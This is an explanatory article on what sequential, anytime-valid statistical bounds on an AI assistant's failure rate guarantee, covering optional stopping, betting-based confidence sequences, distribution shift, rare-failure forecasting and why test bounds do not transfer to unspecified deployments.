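# What a sequential evaluation bound does and does not say about an AI system in deployment

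## Two different questions: when to stop testing, and where the result applies

A sequential evaluation is a test in which the evaluator looks at results as they arrive and uses them to decide when to stop. The approach suits AI systems because running and grading each test case costs money, and early results tend to reveal a system that is clearly good or clearly bad. The result is usually an upper bound on a failure rate, such as "the system fails on fewer than 1% of cases, with 95% confidence". The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and others founded the field of sequential analysis. According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), bounds that stay valid at every sample size were only a small niche in that field until around 2017. Interest in them has grown fast since. These bounds let an evaluator check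 the results after every case, stop for any reason, and still report a valid bound.

That bound applies to the process that generated the test cases, but most people who read it want to know how the system will behave with real users.

### One assistant, two failure rates

Suppose a retailer has built a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders, refunds and deliveries. A failure is a harmful or wrong answer. The retailer tolerates a 1% failure rate and accepts a 5% chance that the bound is wrong.

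The evaluation distribution, P, is the process that generates the test cases. It includes the source of the prompts, the assistant's settings, the scoring method and the assistant's responses, which are partly random. The deployment distribution, Q, is the process that generates the cases and outcomes in real use. The failure rate r_P is the probability that the assistant fails on a random case from P, and r_Q is the corresponding rate for Q.

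These can differ even when the assistant hasn't changed. Say it fails on 0.5% of order-tracking questions and 3% of billing disputes. If the test set is 90% order tracking and 10% billing disputes, then r_P is 0.75%, well within tolerance. If real customers bring 60% order tracking and 40% billing disputes, r_Q is 1.5%. Neither is the assistant's "real" failure rate, because a failure rate is always defined over a particular distribution, and a claim that doesn't specify the distribution is incomplete.

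### What repeated looks cost

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies "run to a fixed plan" (Patra and Jha, 2026, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice). The 95% describes the method over many imagined repetitions, not the probability that one particular interval, already computed, contains the true value. Sequential testing violates the fixed-plan condition, which matters just as much as the percentage.

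For the retailer's assistant, a sound fixed plan is to run 299 cases and report a bound below 1% only if there are no failures. If r_P were exactly 1%, the assistant would pass all 299 cases with probability 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so the plan stays within the error allowance. But suppose one failure turns up, and the evaluator decides, not unreasonably, that it should not rule out the product. The evaluator continues to 473 cases, where the standard one-sided 95% bound for one failure again falls just below 1%. If a second failure turns up, the evaluator extends to 628 cases, where the bound for two failures is also below 1%. Each bound, taken alone, is a correct 95% bound, but the chance of wrongly reporting a figure below 1% at any look rises from 5% to 7.6% with the second look and 9.3% with the third.

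Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. They studied significance tests, but a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a value exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes it, so the test's false-positive rate is also the rate at which the interval misses the true value. For equally spaced looks at accumulating data, the University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give a false-positive rate of 14.2% with 5 looks, 19.3% with 10 and 24.8% with 20. The rate grows by less than 5 percentage points per look because every look reuses the earlier data. The rate is higher when the looks share less data. Two equally spaced looks give 8.3%, whereas looks after 10 and 10,000 observations are nearly independent and give almost 9.75%.

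The chance that an ordinary interval misses the true value at least once keeps rising with the number of looks. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) extends the figures to 37% for 100 looks, 53% for 1,000 and 100% in the limit. This happens because the interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the running average, over an unlimited stretch of data, will occasionally stray from the true value by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

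Deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the data so far is called optional stopping, and it is common. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Pocock surveyed cancer trials and found that 33 of 40 had analysed their results while the trial was still running, and that 22 of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Few of these people were cheating, and it is often right to look. A trial that has already found the better treatment should not go on giving patients the worse one, and an evaluator whose assistant has failed on ten of its first forty cases has no reason to run the other thousand.

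Pocock's remedy was a stricter threshold at each look. With 10 planned looks, testing at about the 1.06% level each time brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%. However, the analyst must fix the number of looks in advance, which an evaluator cannot do if they may be given more budget next month.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

The alternative is to ask for a stronger guarantee from the start. Let C_n be the interval computed after n test cases. An ordinary 95% interval satisfies

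Pr(r_P is in C_n) ≥ 0.95, for each n.

A 95% confidence sequence satisfies

Pr(r_P is in C_n for every n) ≥ 0.95.

The two lines differ only in where "every n" appears. Suppose 1,000 evaluators each test the same assistant on their own random cases. Under the first guarantee, at most about 50 will have a wrong interval at case 100 and at most about 50 at case 500, but not necessarily the same evaluators. Over a long enough run, nearly all of them may have had a wrong interval at some point, and an evaluator who chooses when to stop may stop at that point. Under the second guarantee, at most about 50 evaluators ever have a wrong interval, so the rest can stop at any time and still have a correct one.

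Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that the second line is equivalent to requiring 95% coverage at every stopping time. A stopping time is any rule for deciding, from the data seen so far, whether to stop or continue. "Stop at the first bound below 1%" and "stop when the money runs out" are both examples. A procedure whose error guarantee holds at every stopping time is called anytime-valid. Its intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but one of their constructions stays within a factor of two of the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

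Simulations show the gain clearly. Patra and Jha simulated a two-group study with no true effect and 100 interim looks. The unadjusted test produced a false positive in 37.6% of runs, compared with 2.2% for an anytime-valid procedure. The first figure is close to the one Pocock reported half a century earlier. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports similar rates for a type of survey experiment, about 35% for the conventional test and under 5% for the anytime-valid one, with a check after every 10 respondents from 100 up to 2,500.

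A procedure can remain valid no matter how often we check the results. The usual explanation is a gambling story, and Ramdas and colleagues build the theory on it. The hypothesis under test, which we hope to reject, is that r_P is 1% or more. A gambler who doubts it starts with one unit of money and, before each test case, bets some of it that the assistant will answer properly. A stake of one unit returns 1/0.99 (about 1.01) if the assistant succeeds and nothing if it fails. When r_P is exactly 1%, the average return is 0.99 × 1/0.99 = 1, so the game is fair. When r_P is higher, the average return is below 1. So if the hypothesis is true, no betting plan and no choice of when to stop can raise the gambler's expected wealth above the initial one unit.

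The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-process: a running, never negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Large wealth is evidence against the hypothesis because it would be a surprising thing to win in a game with these odds. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, makes the surprise exact. If the hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

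Pr(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one unit into 20. If he quit on reaching 20 and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, his expected wealth on quitting would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which the rules of the game don't allow. The 5% limit covers the whole game, however long it runs, so it holds no matter how often we check his wealth.

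If a gambler stakes everything each time, his wealth passes 20 after 299 straight successes, so this strategy is equivalent to the fixed plan described earlier. But a single failure leaves him with nothing to bet. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm", and building a good e-process depends largely on choosing how much to hold back. A betting strategy also yields a confidence sequence. The evaluator runs a separate game against each candidate value of r_P and keeps the candidates against which the gambler has never reached 20. By Ville's inequality, the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever being excluded.

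### The law behind the probabilities

Each "Pr" above is a probability under the law that produced the data. In this example that law is P. The formal definition of a confidence sequence in Ramdas and colleagues makes this visible, because the distribution appears in it twice: as the law under which the 95% is calculated, and as the thing whose property (here the failure rate) the interval is meant to contain. Q does not appear at all. (Readers who go to their paper will find a Q in it, but there the letter stands for an alternative hypothesis about the same data.)

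The same holds in more flexible versions of the theory. Howard and colleagues do not require the cases to be independent or the failure rate to stay constant during testing. If the rate drifts, their confidence sequence tracks the average rate over the cases tested so far. This helps an evaluator whose test process changes from week to week, but the result still applies only to the tested cases, not to next month's customers.

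### How deployment can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Three kinds have their own names, depending on which part of the process changes and which stays the same.

Covariate shift is a change in how often each kind of input occurs, while the failure rate on each input stays the same. The billing disputes are an example. The assistant was no worse at them in deployment than in testing, but customers brought more of them.

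Label shift is a change in how often each outcome class occurs, while the cases within each class look the same as before. Suppose refund requests fall into two classes, "refund due" and "refund not due", and the evaluator's test set had equal numbers of each. After a product recall, a refund is due in nine requests out of ten. If the assistant is more likely to refuse a valid claim than to grant an invalid one, its failure rate goes up, even though the requests within each class look the same as they did in testing.

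Concept shift is a change in the outcome for the same input. Suppose a customer asks a retailer's assistant whether she can return opened headphones after three weeks. During testing, the returns window was 30 days, so "yes" was correct. The retailer has since cut the window to 14 days, but nobody has updated the assistant, so it still says "yes" and is now wrong. Updating the assistant can also change the outcome for an input that the evaluator has already tested.

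Real deployments can mix all three. The distinction is still useful because each kind leaves a different part of the evaluation intact, and an argument from P to Q has to rest on that part. Such an argument needs a transfer assumption, which is a stated link between P and Q that lets a bound on r_P imply a bound on r_Q. If the shift is unspecified, meaning that nobody has assumed anything about its kind or size, the bound on r_P puts no limit on r_Q.

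### Timing and population

Patra and Jha distinguish the two questions in general terms. The parts of a study's design they list include monitoring, which covers when the analyst examines the data and the rule for stopping the study, and sampling, which covers who or what gets studied. Unplanned monitoring can invalidate a guarantee. Sampling rarely does, and mainly determines how precise a result is and which population it applies to. In these terms, validity under optional stopping depends on monitoring, while transfer from P to Q is a matter of the population.

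An evaluator can answer one of these questions correctly and the other incorrectly. Suppose one evaluator tests the assistant on prompts written by the retailer's staff, checks a valid confidence sequence after every case, and stops at the first bound below 1%. A second evaluator uses the same stopping threshold but draws cases at random from live customer conversations and computes ordinary intervals. The second evaluator has sampled the right population, but the bound's stated 95% confidence is not valid. Computing a confidence sequence on the same conversations would fix this. The first evaluator has a valid bound on r_P, but testing more staff-written prompts will not turn it into a bound on r_Q. Another 10,000 of them would narrow the interval around r_P, which may be far from r_Q.

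## Computing a bound that survives early stopping

The retailer's evaluator wants to report that r_P is below 1% with 95% confidence, and to stop testing as soon as the results justify it. To do this, the evaluator plays the betting game described above against the claim that r_P is 1% or more. The evaluator chooses a bet, multiplies the gambler's wealth by the return on each case, and stops when the wealth reaches 20.

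### Choices that come before the first case

The evaluator has to choose the population, the sampling method, the scorer and the hypothesis before seeing any results. Suppose the retailer has a program that generates customer questions from templates, filling in products, dates and complaints. P is this program together with the assistant at its current settings and the scorer. Each test case should be an independent draw from the program. If the evaluator ran the easy templates first, the wealth would grow because of that order rather than because of r_P.

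The scorer is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure, and r_P is the failure rate according to that scorer. If the scorer overlooks half of the harmful answers, the bound does not cover them. The bound also requires the assistant to stay the same throughout the test. If a developer repairs it after case 200, the wealth accumulated while testing the old version is not evidence about the new one, and the game must restart with one unit.

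The bet may change from case to case, as long as the evaluator sets it before seeing the outcome. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies the method to experiments on the inner workings of neural networks and writes the wealth after n cases as

K_n(m) = [1 + λ_1(B_1 − m)] × [1 + λ_2(B_2 − m)] × … × [1 + λ_n(B_n − m)].

Here m is the failure rate being tested, B_t is 1 if case t is a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ_t is the bet on case t. A negative λ_t is a bet that failures are rarer than m.

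### Two bets against a 1% failure rate

The boldest bet is the one described earlier, which stakes everything on the assistant never failing. After n successes in a row, the wealth is 1/0.99^n, which first reaches 20 at n = 299. A single failure before then reduces the wealth to zero, and it cannot recover.

A more forgiving bet is that the assistant fails on 0.2% of cases. The multiplier is then the probability of the result at a rate of 0.2%, divided by its probability at a rate of 1%:

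- success: 0.998/0.99 ≈ 1.0081
- failure: 0.002/0.01 = 0.2

This is the same as staking 80% of the wealth on every case and holding back 20%. Without failures, the wealth reaches 20 after 373 cases, since 1.0081^373 is just over 20 (using the unrounded multiplier). One failure divides the wealth by five, so the successes must together multiply it by 100 instead of 20. That takes 573 successes, or 574 cases in all. Each further failure adds about 201 cases.

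| Failures so far | Ordinary bound, one planned look | Bet on no failures | Bet on 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | never | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | never | 775 |

*Cases needed to report a failure rate below 1%.*

The figures in the ordinary bound's column are smaller, but they hold only if the evaluator chose the sample size in advance. Moving down that column as failures turn up raised the chance of a false claim from 5% to 9.3% in the earlier example. An evaluator using the 0.2% bet can move down the last column freely, and that chance stays at or below 5%.

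A poor choice of bet can make the test very long, but it never makes the result invalid. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, the bet on no failures succeeds only 55% of the time, while the 0.2% bet eventually succeeds and takes about 620 cases on average. If the true rate is 0.5%, the assistant is still well within tolerance, but the 0.2% bet loses slightly more than it gains over the long run, and the wealth may never reach 20. If the true rate is 0.75%, as in the earlier example, even the best constant bet takes about 8,700 cases on average, because 0.75% is hard to distinguish from 1%.

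An evaluator who has no estimate of the true rate can let the bet adapt. Asiaee starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it after each result, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. Here the cap increases the number of cases needed. With λ at −0.5, a success multiplies the wealth by only 1.005, so even an assistant that never fails needs more than 600 cases.

### Why the product is a valid e-process

The hypothesis covers every failure rate from 1% upwards, so the game must be fair or unfavourable to the gambler at all of them. With the 0.2% bet and a true failure rate r, the average multiplier is

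(1 − r) × 0.998/0.99 + r × 0.2.

At r = 1%, the average is 0.998 + 0.002 = 1. Since the bet returns less after a failure than after a success, a higher r lowers the average. At 3%, it is 0.984. The same holds for the bet on no failures.

Because the cases are independent, these averages hold whatever has happened so far. So if the hypothesis is true, the expected wealth after the next case is never more than the current wealth. Statisticians call a process with this property a supermartingale. One that starts at 1 and never goes negative is an e-process, so the 5% limit on the chance of ever reaching 20 applies.

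For the same reason, the evaluator may not set a bet after seeing the outcome, or discard a case because the failure "doesn't really count". Either would raise the average multiplier above 1.

### From one test to a bound at every sample size

If the evaluation budget runs out before the wealth reaches 20, the evaluator cannot claim that r_P is below 1%, but the data still support some upper bound. The evaluator finds it by test inversion, playing a separate game against each candidate rate m as described earlier. The bound is the highest m for which the wealth in that game never reached 20.

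The evaluator tests infinitely many candidate rates but needs no correction for multiple testing, because the bound can be wrong only if the game against the true rate rejects that rate.

With the bet on no failures, the wealth against m after n successes is 1/(1 − m)^n, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). It falls to just under 1% after 299 cases, 0.6% after 500 and 0.3% after 1,000. The first failure reduces the wealth to zero in every game, and the bound then stays where it is however much more testing the evaluator does. The 0.2% bet avoids this. After 1,000 cases with two failures, its bound is about 0.77%. An ordinary bound with a single planned look would be 0.63%, which is lower because it doesn't allow the evaluator to stop at any time. But the 0.2% bet cannot push the bound below 0.2%, so an evaluator who hopes for a lower figure needs a different bet.

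Some confidence sequences need far more cases when failures are rare. Asiaee also gives a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. This sequence does not account for how much the results vary. For the retailer's assistant, it would need more than 139,000 failure-free cases to bring the bound below 1%. In Asiaee's experiments, betting cut the number of cases needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

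### A pool, its population and the deployment

So far each case has been a fresh draw from P. Many evaluations work from a fixed list of test items instead, and it is then easy to confuse three different targets:

- the pool average: the failure rate over the items on the list, such as 10,000 questions that the retailer's program has already generated
- the population failure rate, r_P: the rate over everything the program could generate, with the probabilities it uses
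- the deployment failure rate, r_Q: the rate over what customers actually ask.

An evaluator who grades all 10,000 answers knows the pool average exactly. The value of r_P is still uncertain, because another 10,000 questions from the same program would give a slightly different average. The evaluation doesn't measure r_Q, because it involved no customers.

*CELEUS* (2026) is a method for evaluating a language model on a large pool when grading is expensive. It builds a confidence sequence for the pool average, then widens it to cover the population. Each step gets half of the 5% error allowance.

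The first step saves grading by using guesses. The model under test answers every item in the pool, and a cheap calculation then guesses how likely each answer is to be wrong. The evaluator grades one item at a time, choosing at random but favouring items where the guess looks unreliable. After each grade, the evaluator computes an estimate of the pool average in two parts. The first part averages the grades known before this round with the guesses for everything else. The second part corrects for the error that the newly graded item has revealed:

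(grade − guess) / (pool size × probability of choosing that item).

Suppose a pool has four items, of which the second and fourth are failures, so the true average is 0.5. The guesses flag only the fourth, which gives a starting estimate of 0.25. The evaluator chooses the second item with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. If the second item comes up, the estimate becomes 0.25 + 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.875. If any other item comes up, the guess was right and the estimate stays at 0.25. The estimate's average over the random choice is 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.5, which matches the true average. Other probabilities would give the same result, provided every remaining item has some chance of selection. Bad guesses therefore make the estimates noisier but do not bias them, so the estimates can be used in a betting game. For each candidate pool average, a gambler bets half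 the money that the true average is higher and half that it is lower. The evaluator drops a candidate when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/0.025 = 40, because this step has an error allowance of only 2.5%.

The tests of *CELEUS* used three public benchmarks, with between 68,221 and 127,600 items each, and large open models from 2024 or earlier. The procedure stopped when the interval was 5 percentage points wide. Compared with a plain betting method that samples items uniformly, it needed 54% fewer graded items on a sentiment benchmark, 60% fewer on a set of exam questions and 62% fewer on a news classification task. On the exam questions, the median number of graded items fell from 8,144 to 3,242. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, has no anytime-valid guarantee and groups the items using the same data from which it computes its intervals. In a simulation, its final interval missed the true value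 16.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

The savings are in grading only, since the model still has to answer the whole pool. Much of the gain also does not depend on clever selection, since a version of *CELEUS* with no guesses and uniform sampling already needed 37% to 46% fewer grades than the plain method. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found that uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules. They explain that when some items have a very small chance of selection, the gambler has to bet cautiously on every round, so the wealth grows slowly.

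The second step takes the result from the pool to the population. By Hoeffding's inequality, the pool average and the population rate differ by at most

Δ = (U − L) × √(ln(2/α₂) / 2N),

except with probability α₂. Here N is the number of items in the pool, and L and U are the lowest and highest possible loss on an item. For a loss between 0 and 1, an α₂ of 0.025 and a pool of 10,000 items, Δ is about 1.5 percentage points. *CELEUS* adds this amount on each side of the interval. Grading more of the pool doesn't reduce it, because it depends only on the pool's size.

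That makes the method a poor fit for the retailer's question. Even if the evaluator graded all 10,000 answers and found no failures, *CELEUS* would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on r_P, and the pool would need nearly 22,000 items before the correction alone dropped below 1%. The simple betting test can get below 1% with 299 fresh draws if none is a failure. The *CELEUS* bound is very loose when failures are rare because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a failure rate near 50%, where pool averages vary most. An exact binomial bound on the same 10,000 clean answers, at the same 2.5% error, would be about 0.04%. *CELEUS* is better suited to finding a model's accuracy to within a few percentage points.

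The correction also assumes that the items in the pool are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws from the population. An evaluator who cannot say how the pool was assembled can only report the pool average. With the assumption, the bound applies to r_P but not to r_Q, because the assumption describes how the program produced the pool, not how customers produce their questions. *CELEUS* leaves distribution shift to future work.

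*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between pool and population. It separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The paper analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. As a result, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the broader population. If an evaluator reports one accuracy figure with one interval and does not say which accuracy it estimates, the reader cannot tell which comparison the data support.

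Keller and colleagues also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but their answers to any one question were more consistent on the task about simple tables than on the task about logical fallacies. When a model's answers are partly random, the pool average can mean two things. *CELEUS* fixes one result per question, so its pool average describes the recorded answers. Hsu and Shekhar give each question its own probability of a correct answer and average those probabilities, which gives the expected score on a repeat of the test.

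### Rare failures add up even without a shift

Suppose the retailer is lucky and P and Q are identical, so the assistant fails on 0.2% of cases both in testing and in use. With 50,000 conversations a month, it would still give about 100 harmful or wrong answers each month, even though the evaluation was right. A bound on the failure rate doesn't limit the number of failures, which grows with use.

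A retailer may be able to accept 100 wrong answers, but even one severe harm may be unacceptable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each. It produces one harmful output a day on average and has a 63% chance of producing at least one on any given day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares two models over a million queries: one that is 99.9% reliable fails 1,000 times, and one that is 99.999% reliable fails 10 times. Many benchmarks are too small to tell these two apart. An evaluator using the zero-failure bet would need about three million cases without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million.

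Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from much smaller tests. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time, so they estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when given that query. A query that produced a safe answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

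The method extrapolates to those queries in three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert it back to a probability.

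The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top scores follow one of three patterns. The authors argue that the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line, applies here. A test of 1,000 queries shows how the probabilities grow from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, and extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in 100,000.

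Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of 50, so some misses must have been much larger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also made the dangerous error of forecasting too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

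These forecasts are useful, but they don't have the guarantee of a confidence sequence. There is no proven limit on how often they are wrong, and a line through ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test set. Jones and colleagues also simulated deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, so a forecast for billions of queries goes well beyond what they checked. Above all, the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They state this assumption and note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

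Later work has mostly made the probabilities easier to measure. Jones and colleagues usually tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every query took too much computation. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results to estimate the original model's probability. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another estimator whose results could be used in the forecasts.

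Angell and colleagues also show how much testing a single answer per query can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small, safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. When another model reworded the requests without trying to get around the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case rising from about one in a million to 19%. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends on how closely the test queries match the way people will phrase theirs.

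Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. They then multiply the fractions from each stage to estimate the probability of the final event. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and a fifth of the last set crosses the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. Their prompts come from a mathematical construction based on another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially when they changed that model. They describe the results as "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them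 as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

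## Why the bound does not carry over to an unspecified deployment

Suppose the retailer's evaluator has made no mistakes and can report with 95% confidence that r_P is below 1%. This puts no limit on r_Q when the shift is unspecified, and a short proof shows that a better statistical method would not change that.

### Two worlds with the same test data

Suppose two worlds, A and B, have the same assistant and the same test program, so P is identical in both. In world A the assistant answers every customer properly, so r_Q is 0, while in world B it fails every customer, so r_Q is 1. The same assistant could fail every customer in world B if they ask only questions that it gets wrong, or if the retailer changed all its policies the day after the test.

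1. The evaluator computes an upper bound U from the test results up to the stopping point. Those results come from P, and both the decision to stop and the value of U depend only on them. So U has the same probability distribution in both worlds.
2. Suppose the method gives a valid 95% bound on r_Q whatever Q is. Since r_Q is 1 in world B, U must equal 100% there with probability at least 95%.
3. By step 1, U must also equal 100% with probability at least 95% in world A, where the assistant never fails.

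Every failure rate is at most 100%, so a bound of 100% gives no information. The bounds reported the other 5% of the time don't help either, because an evaluator could get the same guarantee without running any tests, by rolling a twenty-sided die and reporting 0% on a 20 and 100% on anything else. A two-sided interval has the same problem. It must contain 0% and 100% with probability at least 95% each, so at least 90% of the time it contains the whole range between them.

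The proof does not depend on the number of test cases. An evaluator who ran the test program forever would learn r_P exactly but still could not tell world A from world B. Statisticians call a quantity like r_Q unidentifiable because different values of it fit the observed data equally well, however much data there is.

A retailer with ordinary customers has good reason to doubt world B and to expect r_Q to be closer to r_P than to 100%. This is consistent with the proof, which shows what the test data can guarantee, not how likely a bad deployment is. But dismissing world B relies on a belief about how P and Q are related, and the 95% confidence level doesn't account for the chance that this belief is wrong. To support the claim that r_Q is below 1%, a transfer assumption has to rule out every world in which P is the same and r_Q is 1% or more, including modest ones, such as a world where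 r_Q is 1.5% because customers bring more billing disputes.

### A true certificate and a 20% failure rate

The two worlds can involve an ordinary deployment. Suppose the assistant always gives a wrong answer when a customer claims for a parcel the courier lost, and never fails on anything else. The test program generates such a claim once every 1,000 questions, so r_P is 0.1%.

The evaluator follows the fixed plan from earlier and runs 299 cases. The chance that none of them is a lost-parcel claim, and so none fails, is 0.999^299, or about 74%. If none fails, the evaluator certifies that the failure rate is below 1%, and r_P is in fact well below that. Then the retailer switches to an unreliable courier, and lost-parcel claims rise to 20% of customers' questions. The assistant hasn't changed, but its failure rate r_Q is now 20%.

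The 26% of runs that include a failure offer only limited protection. With the 0.2% bet, which survives failures, the wealth is certain to reach 20 eventually, after about 470 cases on average. So an evaluator who keeps going will always obtain the certificate, and r_Q will be 20% every time. The 5% error allowance limits only false claims about r_P, so the chance of a false claim about r_Q can be as high as 100%.

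A longer test would very likely turn up some of these failures. A test of 2,995 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one lost-parcel claim, and an evaluator who read the failed transcripts might notice what they had in common. That would be valuable, but it isn't part of the bound. After 10,000 cases with ten failures, an ordinary 95% upper bound on r_P is about 0.17%. The extra testing makes the bound a more accurate estimate for P but moves it further from the 20% failure rate that customers experience.

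In this example, r_Q is the share of customers who have lost a parcel. If none have, r_Q is 0. If the retailer sets up a separate help line for lost parcels and puts this assistant on it, r_Q is 100%. A single assistant with a fixed failure rate on each type of question can therefore be in either world of the proof.

### Confidence sequences that tolerate drift

The confidence sequences of Howard and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, tolerate a failure rate that changes during testing, which may seem to offer a way round the proof. What they bound is the average

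(1/t) × [p_1 + p_2 + … + p_t],

where p_i is the probability that case i fails, given everything that happened before it. The betting argument still works because the gambler bets on the difference between each result and its own p_i. That difference averages zero before every case, however far p_i has moved since the start.

The guarantee survives drift because its target drifts too, and that target never includes the next case.

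Even when every case comes from real use, the average failure rate can stay low after the system gets much worse. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 customer questions with a failure rate of 0.5%, and then an update raises the rate to 50%. After 100 more questions, the expected number of failures is 50 + 50 = 100 in 10,100 uses, an average of 0.99%. A claim that the average is below 1% is still true, although half of the answers are now bad. The average passes 1% only at the 103rd question after the update. A longer good history makes the delay longer. After a million uses at 0.5%, it takes more than 10,200 uses at 50%, and about 5,100 bad answers, to bring the average up to 1%. The upper end of a confidence sequence lies above the average and would pass 1% sooner, but the earlier good results slow its rise too.

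In *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity*, Mineiro and Howard address a harder version of this problem: bounding the whole distribution of a numerical outcome, such as how long the assistant takes to reply, when the process generating it may change in any way. They again bound an average over the past, here the average of the conditional distributions so far. Earlier work had proved that under arbitrary dependence no method can guarantee bands that keep narrowing. They therefore designed bands that are "Always Valid And Sometimes Trivial", meaning that on a hard enough stream the bands stay wide forever. Their method can also bound a distribution other than the one that produced the data, but only if the analyst supplies an importance weight with every observation, which requires already knowing how the two distributions differ.

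### What "distribution-free" means

The phrase "distribution-free" causes similar confusion. It appears most often in work on conformal prediction, a way of putting a range around a single prediction. Suppose the retailer wants the assistant to quote a range of delivery times that contains the true one 95% of the time. In the simplest version, the retailer takes 99 past deliveries that were not used to build the forecasting model and records how far off each forecast was. The range for the next delivery is the forecast plus or minus the 95th smallest of those 99 errors.

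If the next delivery comes from the same process as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The range misses only if that error ranks above 95th, which has a 5% chance of happening. This is true however good or bad the forecasting model is. "Distribution-free" means only that the guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the errors.

A distribution-free guarantee allows P to be any distribution but still requires Q to equal P, so the distribution must not change between the old deliveries and the new one. The argument about ranks requires the 100 deliveries to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If the couriers go on strike, the new error may be the largest of the 100 every time, and the range would then always miss.

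### No guarantee for the next prediction

Can any method keep its guarantee when the process changes without warning? Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that it cannot do so for each prediction individually. In this setting a forecaster issues a range, sees the true outcome, issues the next range, and so on. Let ν_t be the probability that the range issued at time t misses, given everything known when the forecaster issued it. The desired guarantee is

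Pr(ν_t ≤ α for every t) ≥ 1 − δ,

where α is the tolerated miss rate and δ is the error allowance. Forecasters can achieve this when the data are independent and identically distributed. They can also achieve it under a shift if they know the density ratio.

Proposition 3.1 of the paper concerns the case where nothing is known about the shift. For any procedure that issues a finite range at some time t*, and any ε between 0 and 1, however small, there is a changed process that looks the same up to t* but makes ν_t* at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. One can construct this process by choosing a number K so large that the range lies between −K and K with probability at least 1 − ε, then shifting the next outcome so far beyond K that it has almost no chance of landing between −K and K. The forecaster has to commit to the range before seeing the outcome, so the range almost certainly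 misses.

This is the two-world argument again, with the stream's history in place of the test data. The result assumes that the outcome can be arbitrarily large and that a shift of any size can come at any time. The only exceptions are unbounded ranges, such as "your parcel will arrive at some point", which correspond to a failure bound of 100%.

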